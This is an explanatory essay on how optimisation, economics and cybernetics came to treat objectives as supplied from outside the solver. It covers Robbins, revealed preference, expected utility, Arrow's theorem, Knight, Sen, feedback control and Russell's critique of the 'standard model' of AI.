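# How the exogenously given objective became the default in control, operations research and economics

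## What it means for an objective to be given from outside

In most formal methods for choosing well, somebody specifies what counts as a good result, and a procedure then searches for the action that best achieves it. What the procedure has to achieve is its *objective*, which might be a temperature to hold, a picture of the finished jigsaw, or a rule that scores every possible budget. An objective is *exogenous* when somebody fixes it outside the procedure, which takes it as input and cannot revise it. During the twentieth century, exogenous objectives became the norm in economics, control engineering (the design of devices that steer other devices), operations research (the use of mathematics to run organisations) and artificial intelligence. Some people in those fields rejected this approach and built their own methods.

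### The parts of a decision problem

A cook is deciding what to make for dinner. Her available *actions* are making a lentil stew, an omelette or a roast chicken. Her *model* is her rough knowledge of what each leads to: the stew costs £4 and takes 50 minutes, the omelette £5 and 15 minutes, and the chicken £11 and 90 minutes. Her *objective* ranks the results, for example "the cheapest dinner that is ready within an hour". The *solver* is the procedure that finds an answer from the actions, model and objective. Here the cook compares the three dinners herself and chooses the stew. An airline with thousands of flights to schedule would use a computer program. If the cook now wants the quickest dinner under £6, the same search through the same list produces the omelette.

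Mathematicians usually want the objective in a stricter form, an *objective function*: a rule that gives every possible outcome or plan one number, to make as large or as small as possible. It has many other names, as Cottle, in *Objective Function*, an encyclopedia entry, explains. "Loss function", "profit function" and "social welfare function" are all objective functions, and the name mostly reflects what the number measures. The usual textbook layout, which the Stanford course notes *Efficiency Is the Enemy* reproduce, is:

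minimise f₀(x), subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m

For the cook, x is the dish, f₀(x) is its price, and the one constraint is that the cooking time, f₁(x), must not exceed b₁, which is 60 minutes. The model has no symbol of its own because it is part of the functions, which return a price of 4 and a time of 50 minutes for the stew only because the cook has already predicted what the shop will charge and how fast lentils soften. A want can be written as either the objective or a constraint. Price and time swapped these roles when the cook changed her mind, though she cared about both before and after.

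Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, found that each part of an optimization problem involves someone's judgement. Designers often write ethical standards, especially fairness, as constraints, so the objective function alone may not show everything a method has to achieve. Designers also choose which actions to consider. A designer who wants the best regulatory fine may reduce the decision to a dollar figure, which leaves out the officials who deliberate over fines and the question of whether they should have that power. A delivery company may plan its routes with a model that treats each truck's fuel efficiency as constant, regardless of its speed or the number of traffic lights it meets. The objective is therefore one of several things that come from outside the solver. Unlike the model's fuel figure, which the company can check against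 the pump, the objective can't be checked for correctness with any similar instrument.

### Three assumptions that usually travel together

People who speak of a "given" objective tend to mean three things at once.

- **Separability.** Somebody can state the objective without mentioning the solver, so that a different solver could take over the same statement and work to it.
- **Outside supply.** Somebody other than the solver provides the objective.
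- **Completeness.** The objective ranks every result the solver could bring about, leaves out nothing that matters, and is available before work begins.

All three hold if a householder with simple tastes writes "cheapest dinner within the hour" on a card, means exactly that, and hands the card to the cook, but each can also hold without the others.

Suppose the cook lives alone and writes the card for herself. The objective is separable, because anyone could follow the card, but nobody else supplied it. It is also incomplete, because halfway through making the stew she remembers that she has eaten lentils every night this week, which the card doesn't account for.

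Suppose a guest asks a cook to make something she would be proud of. The objective comes from outside, but what it requires depends on this particular cook, since another would be proud of something else. She may only find out what would satisfy it while she is cooking.

The oddest case is an objective that is complete but neither comes from someone else nor can be written down. Suppose a cook wants to recreate her grandmother's soup. She could rank any two bowls by tasting them, and nothing else about the dinner matters to her, so her ranking is complete before she starts cooking. But she can apply it only by tasting, which is also how she searches for the right soup.

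Separability is probably the assumption that looks safest and fails most often in practice. The designer is supposed to state the objective before looking for a solver, but, as Laufer and colleagues describe, often states it with the solver's limits in mind. People who fit statistical models sometimes choose a measure of error because it is easy to compute with. Or they replace the problem with a *relaxation*, an easier problem that allows every option the original did, and usually more, and never scores an original option as worse than before. For example, planning a recipe is harder when only whole eggs are allowed than when 2.4 eggs are, so the designer solves the second problem and rounds the answer. Sometimes the rounded answer is provably close to the best one. Where nobody has checked, the solver's limits have in effect helped to determine the objective.

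When an objective is given from outside, the usual sign is that nobody explains where it came from. *Efficiency Is the Enemy* complains that a reader can search a whole optimisation textbook without learning how to put a real problem into the standard form or where the objective function comes from. Textbook writers can leave this out only if they expect someone else to deal with it.

How completely an objective can be stated in advance depends heavily on the task. In chess the rules define winning, and Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a leading textbook, uses the game as a case where the objective comes built in. Its contrasting case is the self-driving car. "Reach the destination safely" is an incomplete instruction because every road carries some risk of injury, so a car with safety as its strict goal would stay in the garage. Someone has to decide how much risk is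 acceptable to save a minute, how far the car may annoy other drivers, and how hard it may brake with a passenger inside. The people who posed the problem of finding the cheapest adequate diet also left most of what makes food a meal out of the objective. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, recalls in BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht* that the mathematical solution came down to flour, navy beans, cabbage and evaporated milk.

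An objective can also be incomplete because the person is still forming it. *Is choosing your favorite an optimization problem*, a 2021 blog post, describes shopping for a drill. New considerations keep turning up during the search, such as whether other tools could share the charger and battery, and eventually the shopper stops and chooses using whatever preferences they have by then. The post also considers whether the shopper had one very complicated preference function from the start, which already included a taste for more information and a concern for long-term wants. This explanation is always available, but nobody could have written that function down before the shopping began, so it makes the objective complete but no longer separable.

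Doubt about the objective is manageable when nothing can resolve it. A cook who doesn't know whether her guest likes chilli, and can't find out, can average over the two possibilities and treat the average as her objective. Russell accepts this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, but points out that the averaging is invalid if more evidence about the true objective could still arrive. If the guest is in the kitchen, a cook who averages without asking is making a mistake. Treating the objective as complete therefore rules out learning more about it while pursuing it.

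Recht's own test for when optimisation makes sense resembles the completeness assumption. Kun (2026) summarises it in *Irrational Decision Book Review*: the objective must be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time, the people affected must agree that a mathematical answer is good enough for practical purposes, and someone must be able to express the problem as an optimisation. Kun, who works on compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions), offers them as an example of a problem that can pass such a test and still not be fully optimised. The measures of a good compiler are clear (correctness, speed, memory and power use), but engineers don't search for the best overall translation. They split the job into stages and use rules of thumb, because a full search would take longer than anyone will wait for a program to compile.

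### Russell's claim that five fields share one model

In *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the textbook with the chess and car examples, defines the "standard model" of AI as "Machines that optimize an exogenously specified objective". He attributes the same model to control theory, statistics, operations research and economics. According to his essay on the problem of control, control theorists minimise cost functions, operations researchers maximise rewards, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise the utility of individuals, the welfare of groups or the profit of corporations. In AI, a problem-solving program receives a cost function and a test for when it has reached the goal, while a reinforcement learning program (one that learns by trial and error) receives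 a rule for handing out rewards.

Russell makes the claim to attack the model. He thinks people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly outside a laboratory, and he wants machines that are uncertain about the objective and learn it from human behaviour. That may be why his wording varies. "Exogenously specified" means that the objective comes from outside, while the "fixed, known objective" in *The history and future of AI* (Russell, 2021) and the "fully specified" one in the textbook describe completeness. A field could easily assume one without the other. For example, a thermostat maker relies on someone to set the temperature, but needn't believe that temperature is all the household cares about.

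Russell traces the model back to Aristotle, who wrote, "We deliberate not about ends, but about means", and then to Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in 1662 that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with an inner quantity he called utility in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory axioms in 1944. In this tradition the decision-maker is normally a person or a group pursuing its own ends. Russell says that the definition of rationality suits humans, who are entitled to their own objectives, and that the error was to transfer it to machines, which are not. If he is right, the assumption that the objective comes from outside is the most recent of the three, and a history that begins with Aristotle explains it less well than the other two.

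In *Human Compatible* (2020), a review of Russell's book of the same name, Bayesian Investor was unsure how standard the "standard model" was. The reviewer saw no consensus of experts promoting it, and few people seemed to be defending it against Russell. It looked more like a simple way to think about goals in the abstract. The reviewer also thought researchers had been right to put off studying uncertain objectives, because it would have complicated the AI of the time for no clear gain.

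One reply to the review is that nobody ever decided on the model, but this doesn't matter because the algorithms rely on it anyway. On this view, nearly all algorithms in search, constraint satisfaction, logic, reinforcement learning and deep learning require some specification of the goal, because that is how people do AI research. The reply makes an exception for human–robot interaction, where researchers have had to face how hard it is to write objectives down. Rohin Shah (2019) describes the field in much the same way in his *Alignment Newsletter* summary of Russell's book, and Russell and Norvig concede that almost all the technical material in their own textbook belongs to the standard model.

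This seems right about practice. A search algorithm needs a description of what it is searching for as an input, which explains why the objective is separable. But it doesn't follow that someone other than the solver must supply that description, or that it must cover everything of value. Nor does the need for a description explain why so many fields settled on a single number to maximise.

Economics also fits Russell's list awkwardly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts economists, whose central task is to understand the world, with reinforcement learning researchers, who belong to a "control culture". An economist's model includes a specification of people's preferences, and the hard part is to tell from data whether it is the true model or a rival that fits equally well. Laufer and colleagues similarly distinguish optimisation that describes how somebody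 behaves from optimisation that dictates what to do. The difference matters when the objective is wrong, because an economist who attributes the wrong utility function to shoppers gets a bad prediction, which new data may expose, while an engineer who writes the wrong cost function gets a machine that does the wrong thing. Economists also dictate what to do when they advise governments, so economics includes both kinds of optimisation. Russell's claim holds up well as a description of the form of the mathematics in the five fields, but whether it correctly describes who gives an objective to whom needs checking in each field.

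### What there is to explain

The mathematics of maximising and minimising is far too old to be the answer. Cottle notes that scientists had used what amounts to an objective function for centuries, under other names or none. His example is the method of multipliers, which Joseph-Louis Lagrange (1736–1813) devised to find the best value of a quantity under fixed conditions. *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization*, a University of Wisconsin essay, cites an example from physics, the principle of least action, a minimum principle that governs the motion of planets and rays of light. But nobody gives a ray of light its objective. The physicist discovers which quantity the path minimises and never has to ask whether it is the right one to want.

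The question of who should state the objective comes up once people apply the mathematics of optimization to a supply plan, a public policy or a machine. Many of these uses are recent. The term "objective function" seems to date from the work of George Dantzig, who brought it into American military planning after 1947. Recht, in the abstract of a SILO seminar talk, *The Irrational Decision*, places the beginning in the 1940s, when mathematicians and engineers set out to design machines that could make critical decisions under uncertainty. He emphasizes the computer's role, which Kun doubts, arguing that nearly all the failures Recht describes could have happened with pencil and paper. Kun's doubt matters because a fast solver makes a stated objective more useful but doesn't settle who should state it or whether it leaves anything out.

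The historical question is therefore which of the three assumptions each field adopted, when, and why.

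## How economics came to take ends as given

Economists took ends as given before electronic computers existed, but these were the ends of the people they studied. Lionel Robbins, a young professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), gave the standard statement of this approach in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He defined economics as the science of human behaviour seen as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Howson (2020), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, describes this as still the most widely used definition of the subject. A reviewer for the Cato Institute notes that even Gary Becker adopted it, though his mathematical and statistical economics was far removed from the Austrian school that influenced Robbins.

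### Robbins's neutral economist

At the time, most English-speaking economists defined their subject as the study of the causes of material welfare. Robbins thought this failed to describe what they actually did. Their theory of wages covered orchestra players as well as sewage collectors, though only the sewage collectors' work serves material welfare. Under the definition, Robinson Crusoe's conversations with his parrot fell outside economics, but they would be hard to exclude if he returned home and performed them on stage for a living. In each case, a person wants several things, lacks the time or materials for all of them, and could use what he has in more than one way. He has to choose, and an economist can study how he chooses regardless of what he wants.

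Robbins illustrated this neutrality with a community of pleasure-seekers whom a preacher like Savonarola converts to asceticism. The rent of vineyards falls and the rent of quarries for church masonry rises. Economists can explain both changes with the same theory. Economics, he wrote, "takes the ends as given in scales of relative valuation". By an end he meant only a tendency in someone's conduct that an observer can define and understand, and he didn't assume that a person's ends fit together.

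He also thought that a problem with only one end was not an economic problem. If Crusoe has a small stock of wood and wants it only for a fire, then how he uses it depends on what he knows about fires, and his problem is one of technique. If he also wants a fence, he has to decide how much fencing a warmer fire is worth, and the problem becomes economic. By this standard, an engineer who minimises a cost function that somebody else wrote is solving a problem of technique, because that person has already weighed the ends.

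The neutrality mattered most in arguments about tax. Many English economists justified moving income from rich to poor by the law of diminishing marginal utility, which says that each extra unit of something is worth less to a person than the one before. They argued that a rich man values his last pound less than a poor man does, so the transfer raises total satisfaction. Robbins accepted the law for one person but not the comparison between two. If two economists disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A, or offer him the choice and watch. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking won't settle it, because A and B may each claim more, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. If a member of a high caste insisted that his people got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as a lower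 caste, Robbins thought others could call the view hateful but couldn't refute it.

This establishes less than Robbins wanted. He was right that an economist can't compare two people's satisfaction from their choices alone. His stronger claim, that no evidence bears on the comparison, depends on a narrow idea of evidence, since people make such comparisons every day from what they know of each other's lives. Robbins attributed these everyday comparisons to convention. He was happy for governments to assume, for convenience, that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and objected only when economists presented the assumption as a finding. He added that even a perfect measure of total satisfaction wouldn't show that a government ought to increase it.

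He left the economist the task of tracing consequences. A tariff on wheat is wasteful if the aim is to satisfy consumers as fully as possible. If the aim is to secure the food supply in case of war, the tariff is wasteful only if the same security was available for less. Sometimes two ends turn out to be incompatible. For example, a country can't have both stable prices and stable exchange rates when conditions change at different speeds at home and abroad. The ends are fixed in the theory, but a citizen may well drop one after learning what they would have to give up for it.

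### From pleasure to a ranking

Robbins's scales of valuation were rankings, and other economists were rebuilding the theory of the consumer so that it needed only rankings. The economists who put utility at the centre of their subject in the 1870s had thought of it as an amount of pleasure. One of them, William Stanley Jevons, hoped to measure it through prices. Herfeld (2019), in *Imagination Rather Than Observation in Econometrics*, points out that his reasoning was circular, because he explained prices by marginal utility and then proposed to infer marginal utility from prices. Dimand (2023), in *Irving Fisher, Ragnar Frisch, and the Elusive Quest for Measurable Utility*, credits Francis Edgeworth (1881) and Irving Fisher (1892) with finding that a theory of what people buy did not need amounts of utility.

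Suppose a cook likes roast chicken best, then an omelette, then lentil stew. An economist can give the three dinners utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and 6, and either set predicts the same choice. Such utilities are *ordinal*, meaning that only their order carries information.

The same goes for quantities. Let U(x, y) be the cook's utility from x eggs and y loaves. Replacing U with some F(U) that rises whenever U rises multiplies both marginal utilities by the same factor, F′(U), so the ratio between them stays the same. That ratio is the rate at which she would swap eggs for bread, and an economist who knows it for every combination can work out what she will buy, given her budget and the prices. In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (1934), Hicks and Allen, both then at the LSE, made this rate their starting point. For a small change that leaves her no better or worse off,

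dx + R dy = 0

where R is the number of eggs that would make up for the loss of one loaf, if she goes on trading at the same rate.

Ordinal utility went further than Robbins had, because it left some familiar ideas, such as diminishing marginal utility, with no meaning even for one person. If one, two and three eggs give utilities of 10, 18 and 24, each egg adds less than the one before (10, then 8, then 6). Squaring the numbers gives 100, 324 and 576, which keeps the order, but now each egg adds more than the one before.

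Dimand concludes that economists strengthened their theory of demand but weakened the basis of welfare economics, the branch that judges policies by how well off they leave people. Fisher and the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch tried to restore that basis by looking for a class of goods whose marginal utility didn't depend on how much a person had of anything else. They hoped to use it to measure the marginal utility of money and so judge whether an income tax was fair, but they never found such a class.

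### Recovering the ranking from purchases

Even an ordinal ranking was something in a person's head. In 1938 Samuelson, then a young researcher at Harvard, complained that the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he proposed to work from purchases alone. If a shopper buys basket x when she could have afforded a different basket y, she reveals a preference for x over y. His consistency condition, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, is that she never also reveals a preference for y over x. With p for the prices when she buys x, q for the prices when she buys y, and p·x for the cost of basket x at prices p, the condition is:

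if p·y ≤ p·x, then q·x > q·y

Suppose a bag of lentils costs £1 and a box of eggs £2, and a shopper spends £10 on four bags and three boxes. Two bags and four boxes would also have cost £10, so she has turned that basket down. Next week eggs fall to £1 and she buys the two bags and four boxes for £6. Her old basket would have cost £7, so she hasn't contradicted herself. But if eggs had risen to £3 and she had bought the two bags and four boxes, she would have broken the axiom, because she would have spent £14 when her old basket cost £13.

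The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time. With three or more goods, a shopper can satisfy it and still have circular preferences, preferring basket x to y, y to z and z to x. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out such circles, and showed that a shopper who obeys it buys as if she were maximising a utility function. Samuelson's purpose had changed by then, as Stanley Wong's *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* recounts. He had wanted to get rid of utility in 1938, but by 1948 he was using market behaviour to construct a person's indifference map, the set of curves that represents her ranking of baskets.

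According to Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, economists based their theory first on pleasure, then on preference rankings, and then on choices, partly to bring it closer to what they could observe, but they never agreed on where observation entered the theory. One difficulty is that purchases reveal a ranking only if the ranking doesn't change between shopping trips. A shopper who violates the weak axiom may be inconsistent, or her tastes may have changed since last week. An economist who sees only her receipts can't tell which, and so has to assume that her tastes are stable before testing whether they are consistent.

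### Numbers from gambles

A ranking of dinners predicts what a cook will choose when she knows what she will get. It doesn't predict whether she would give up a certain omelette for an even chance of chicken or stew. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made such choices into a way of measuring utility. They assumed that a person can rank gambles as well as outcomes. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem*, a reference page, lists the four axioms that her ranking has to satisfy:

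- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, she likes L at least as much as N.
- *Continuity*: if M falls between L and N in her ranking, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M.
- *Independence*: if she prefers L to M, she also prefers a gamble with some chance of L to the same gamble with M in its place.

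A person who satisfies all four chooses as if she had given each outcome a number and were maximising *expected utility*, the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

To find the numbers, an economist can set the best outcome, chicken, at 1 and the worst, stew, at 0. He then offers the cook either a certain omelette or a gamble between chicken and stew, and varies the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at a 70% chance of chicken, then:

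u(omelette) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The number now predicts choices she hasn't faced. An even chance of omelette or stew is worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to her, so she should prefer a 40% chance of chicken with stew otherwise. This prediction assumes independence. Since she is indifferent between an omelette and a 70% chance of chicken, she can swap one for the other inside a larger gamble, so an even chance of an omelette becomes a 35% chance of chicken.

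These numbers give more information than a ranking but less than Jevons wanted. The economist could have set chicken at 100 and stew at 20, which would make the omelette 76, and the step from stew to omelette would still be 70% of the step from stew to chicken. The 0.7 mixes how much she likes omelettes with how she feels about taking chances. Robbins's objection also still stands, because the 0 and the 1 are set by convention for each person separately, so two people who both come out at 0.7 needn't enjoy omelettes equally.

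Completeness is the axiom closest to the idea of a complete objective, and many philosophers doubt that rationality requires it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, they think rationality constrains the judgements a person makes but doesn't oblige her to compare every pair of options. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other conditions.

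Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted probabilities as objective chances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage treated them as degrees of belief and derived them, as well as utilities, from choices. He started with preferences among *acts*, each of which has an outcome in every possible *state* of the world. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, means free hands if it stays dry and a soaking if it rains. Someone who would rather win £10 if it rains than £10 if a coin lands heads must think rain more likely than heads. From enough such comparisons, and axioms that keep them consistent, Savage derived a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome. An economist could then infer from a person's choices both her objective and part of her model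 of the world.

Separating a person's beliefs from her desires requires assuming that a prize is worth the same to her in every state. If the prize is an umbrella, she may prefer to win it if it rains because that is when she would need it, so her bet reveals little about the weather she expects. The probabilities and utilities derived from her preferences also need not match anything in her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mentions the possibility that someone's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms but have little to do with her actual beliefs and desires.

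### Who writes society's objective

From Fisher to Savage, economists treated the objective as belonging to the person under study and inferred it from her behaviour. An economist who advises a government can't do this, because one person's purchases don't show what a society prefers. Robbins had noticed the problem in a communist economy, where he said the executive would have to organise production by its own valuations rather than those of consumers. Utilitarians proposed maximising total satisfaction, but if Robbins was right, they could no longer present this as science.

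Abram Bergson, a friend of Samuelson's at Harvard, proposed in 1938 that economists should write the value judgement down openly as a function, now known as the *social welfare function*. In its most general form it can depend on anything in the economy, including how much each household consumes and how much work each person does. In the version economists use most, it depends on how well each of n people does by his or her own ranking:

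W = W(U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ)

Samuelson took up the social welfare function in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) and declined to ask where it came from. It could express the ethics of a benevolent despot, an egotist, a misanthrope, the state or God. He required only that it rank every possible condition of the economy and that the ranking be transitive. Such a function is an objective in the designer's sense, because it is complete and comes from outside the analysis, and the economist's task is to find what maximises it.

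Some of the economist's advice doesn't depend on whose ethics the function expresses. Suppose Ann would give up to four eggs for a loaf, and Ben would accept as few as two. If they trade a loaf for three eggs, both gain, so any function that counts a gain to both as an improvement ranks the trade above no trade. The rest of the advice depends on which function is chosen. Suppose one policy leaves Ann with £20,000 and Ben with £10,000, and another leaves each with £14,000. A function that adds up incomes ranks the first policy higher, while one that counts only the poorest person's income ranks the second higher. Ann prefers the first policy and Ben the second, and their rankings don't determine which function to use.

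Kenneth Arrow asked whether society's ranking could come from the citizens themselves. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) he took individual values as data, while acknowledging that some economists thought this unrealistic, and looked for a rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking for society. In the form that textbooks now usually give, he asked for four things:

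- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- If everyone prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
- Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
- There is no dictator, someone whose preferences society follows whatever everybody else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all four.

Majority voting cannot rank three options when three people rank them ABC, BCA and CAB, because two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Awarding two points for a first place and one for a second always produces a ranking, but the order of A and B can then depend on where voters place C. If three people rank ABC and two rank BCA, B beats A by 7 points to 6. If those two move C to last place and rank BAC, A beats B by 8 to 7, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

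Later, simpler versions of the proof start with a group that can decide for society and shrink it to one person. A group is decisive if society follows it whenever its members agree about two options. The whole population is decisive, because society respects unanimity. Suppose a decisive group is divided in two, and one half ranks three options ABC, from best to worst, the other half ranks them BCA, and everyone outside the group ranks them CAB. The whole group prefers B to C, so society ranks B above C. If society also ranks A above C, the ABC half has prevailed on that pair against everyone else. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A, so society ranks B above A, and the BCA half has prevailed against everyone else. Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, so the winning half will prevail on that pair whenever everyone else disagrees with it. A further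 step shows that it is decisive on every pair. Repeating the division leaves one decisive person, who is a dictator.

Samuelson replied that a social welfare function only has to rank outcomes for actual people with their actual preferences, so he didn't need a rule that works for every possible set of rankings. That seems a fair defence of the function, but it leaves open who should write it. Amartya Sen and others later showed that acceptable rules exist if they may use comparisons of welfare between people, such as which of them is worst off. Robbins had excluded these comparisons from science, so whoever writes the function has to supply them as a value judgement or find a better kind of evidence for them than he thought possible.

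### Whether wants can be data

The most thorough attack on given wants came ten years before Robbins's essay, in Knight's *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation* (1922). Knight did not think ends are given. He wrote that the ordinary person chiefly wants not the satisfaction of existing wants "but more, and better wants". Like Robbins, he started from the idea that to economise is to use resources wisely in achieving given ends, and he argued that if ends really were given, every human activity would be economic and ethics would have no subject of its own.

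Frank Knight, who later taught at Chicago, meant this as an observation about how people see themselves while they act. A chess player acts as if capturing his opponent's pieces were the supreme value in life, though he knows it isn't. Other economists had already complained that wants are unstable. J. M. Clark had pointed out that one department of a firm produces the desires that its other departments satisfy. Knight made the stronger claim that wants change by their own nature, because a person who gets what she wants uses it as a base for wanting something else. In another passage, which Econlib (2013) quotes, he called life "an exploration in the field of values".

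Knight anticipated the objection that criticising an end requires a standard, and that this standard is only another end, which an economist can add to the data. He conceded that there was no escape from this within science. Economics could survive as an abstract study of the form of conduct, with laws such as "people prefer more wealth to less", where wealth means whatever they currently want. The criticism of values would have to resemble literary criticism, with no rule except to use good judgement. Knight gives good reason to think that a utility function describes a person at one moment, and that she may not regard it as final, but he doesn't offer a designer anything to use instead.

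He had also attacked the maxim *de gustibus non est disputandum*, that there is no disputing about tastes. In 1977 the Chicago economists Gary Becker and George Stigler (who had been Knight's student) took the maxim as the title of a paper and gave it a new sense. They argued that tastes aren't worth disputing because they are stable over time and much the same in everyone, so when behaviour changes, an economist should look for a change in prices or incomes.

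One of their examples is the person who grows fond of good music. In their account she doesn't want concerts as such. She wants appreciation, which she produces from listening time and from the skill she has built up by listening before:

appreciation = M(hours, skill)

If a novice needs an hour to get one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener needs half an hour, the experienced listener goes to more concerts because appreciation has become cheaper for her in time. Her taste for it hasn't changed. This resembles the suggestion that the shopper looking for a drill had one very complicated preference function all along, except that Stigler and Becker require the economist to name what became cheaper.

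Stigler and Becker admitted that they couldn't prove their thesis directly, but they did show that a new habit needn't be evidence of a new taste, and that economists who explain a puzzle by a change of taste have often stopped looking too soon. Their argument isn't much of an answer to Knight. Their equations also fit a woman who listens to difficult music because she thinks she ought to like it, but only because an economist can always add a new motive to the list of things she was producing.

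Sen's essay "Rational Fools", also published in 1977, is about what a single preference ranking leaves out even when it is stable. His objection was different from Herbert Simon's argument that people lack the time and knowledge to maximise, and from psychologists' experimental findings that preferences shift with the way a question is put. Sen distinguished *sympathy* from *commitment*. Someone who acts to stop a stranger's torture because it makes her feel sick acts from sympathy, and her own welfare improves when she succeeds. If the torture leaves her feeling no worse but she thinks it wrong and acts to stop it, she acts from commitment, and she may knowingly choose what is worse for her.

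An economist who sees only the choice will record the same preference in both cases. This may not matter if he wants to predict what she will do next, and Sen's argument does not rule out using revealed preference for that purpose. But it does harm when someone puts her utility into a social welfare function as a measure of how well off she is, because the function will then count her sacrifices as benefits to her.

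Sen proposed describing a person by a ranking of rankings. A smoker may act on a ranking that puts smoking above going without, yet prefer to have the opposite ranking. This formalizes Knight's "better wants", though an economist could then take the ranking of rankings as given, as Knight had foreseen.

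## Purpose as a set point in cybernetics

Samuelson tried to infer what a shopper wants from her purchases alone. Five years later, the Harvard physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow took a similar approach to torpedoes and cats in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They argued that a scientist can see from the outside whether something has a purpose, and that purposeful things generally work by *negative feedback*, meaning that they respond to their distance from a goal by acting to reduce it. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener gave the study of control and communication in animals and machines its name.

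### How a thermostat holds a temperature

A householder turns a thermostat's dial to 20°C. This is the *set point*, the value at which the device is to hold the temperature. A sensor measures the actual temperature, T, and the device subtracts it from the set point, r, to get the *error*:

e = r − T

The simplest thermostats switch the heating on when the error grows past some small amount and off when it disappears. Others supply heat in proportion to the error. Suppose the heater gives K kilowatts for each degree of error, and each kilowatt keeps the house 3 degrees warmer than the air outside, which is at T₀. The house then settles where

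T = T₀ + 3K(r − T), or T = (T₀ + 3Kr) / (1 + 3K)

If K is 10 and it is 5°C outside, the house settles at 19.5°C. If the temperature outside falls to −5°C, it settles at 19.2°C. The ten-degree drop outdoors lowers the indoor temperature by about a third of a degree, though the thermostat does not measure the outdoor temperature. It would respond in the same way to an open window, because it reacts only to the error.

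These equations include the set point r but no rule for changing it, because the householder chooses it. *The Things We Do*, a book about purposeful behaviour, describes the same arrangement in a car's cruise control, where the desired speed enters as a separate signal from outside the loop.

A set point is also much less than a complete objective. The householder might prefer 18°C if it saved her £2 a day, but a target for one variable can't express that trade. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, pointed out that a control system controls what it senses, so it is useful only if its sensor responds to the thing the user cares about and to nothing else. If someone puts a lamp next to the thermostat, the sensor stays at 20°C while the bedrooms go cold. Powers suggested the label "irrelevant side effects" for effects of a control system that never return to its sensor.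 In this example they include the gas bill, which matters to the householder but doesn't affect the loop.

### Whether purpose is in the machine or in the description

The 1943 paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it, as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed to study only how an object and its surroundings affect each other, ignoring what the object is made of. They counted behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

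This definition excludes many machines. A roulette wheel is designed to have no goal. A clock has a use, but its movement isn't directed at any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. But the paper calls machines such as target-seeking torpedoes "intrinsically purposeful", because seeking a target is part of how they work.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserved the word *teleological* for purposeful behaviour guided by its error relative to the goal while it is under way. A cat chasing a mouse qualifies because it keeps correcting its course towards where the mouse is about to be, whereas a snake strikes at a frog too quickly to correct its aim. Scientists distrusted teleology because it seemed to let a later event cause an earlier one. Feedback does not require this, since a target-seeking torpedo turns in response to its present error.

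Feedback also offered a possible explanation for how purposeful movement fails. A machine that responds too strongly to an error overshoots, which creates a larger error on the other side, and then swings back even further. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Such a patient sits normally, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth. They proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

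The word "intrinsically" overstates what the paper shows, though. The seeking is built into the torpedo, but a navy decided what it should seek. The paper classifies behaviour by how it looks from outside, which doesn't show who chose the goal.

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought the definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he noted that under them a motionless object exhibits behaviour if other things move around it. He also noted that "correlation", in its ordinary sense, means only that two things stand in some relation, so a boulder that rolls downhill and stops against a wall would count as having reached its goal. Taylor's underlying complaint was that nobody can identify the goal of a lifeless object without implicitly bringing in human purposes. If a torpedo misses and sinks to the seabed, an observer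 who says its goal was the ship rather than the seabed may be relying on what he knows about navies.

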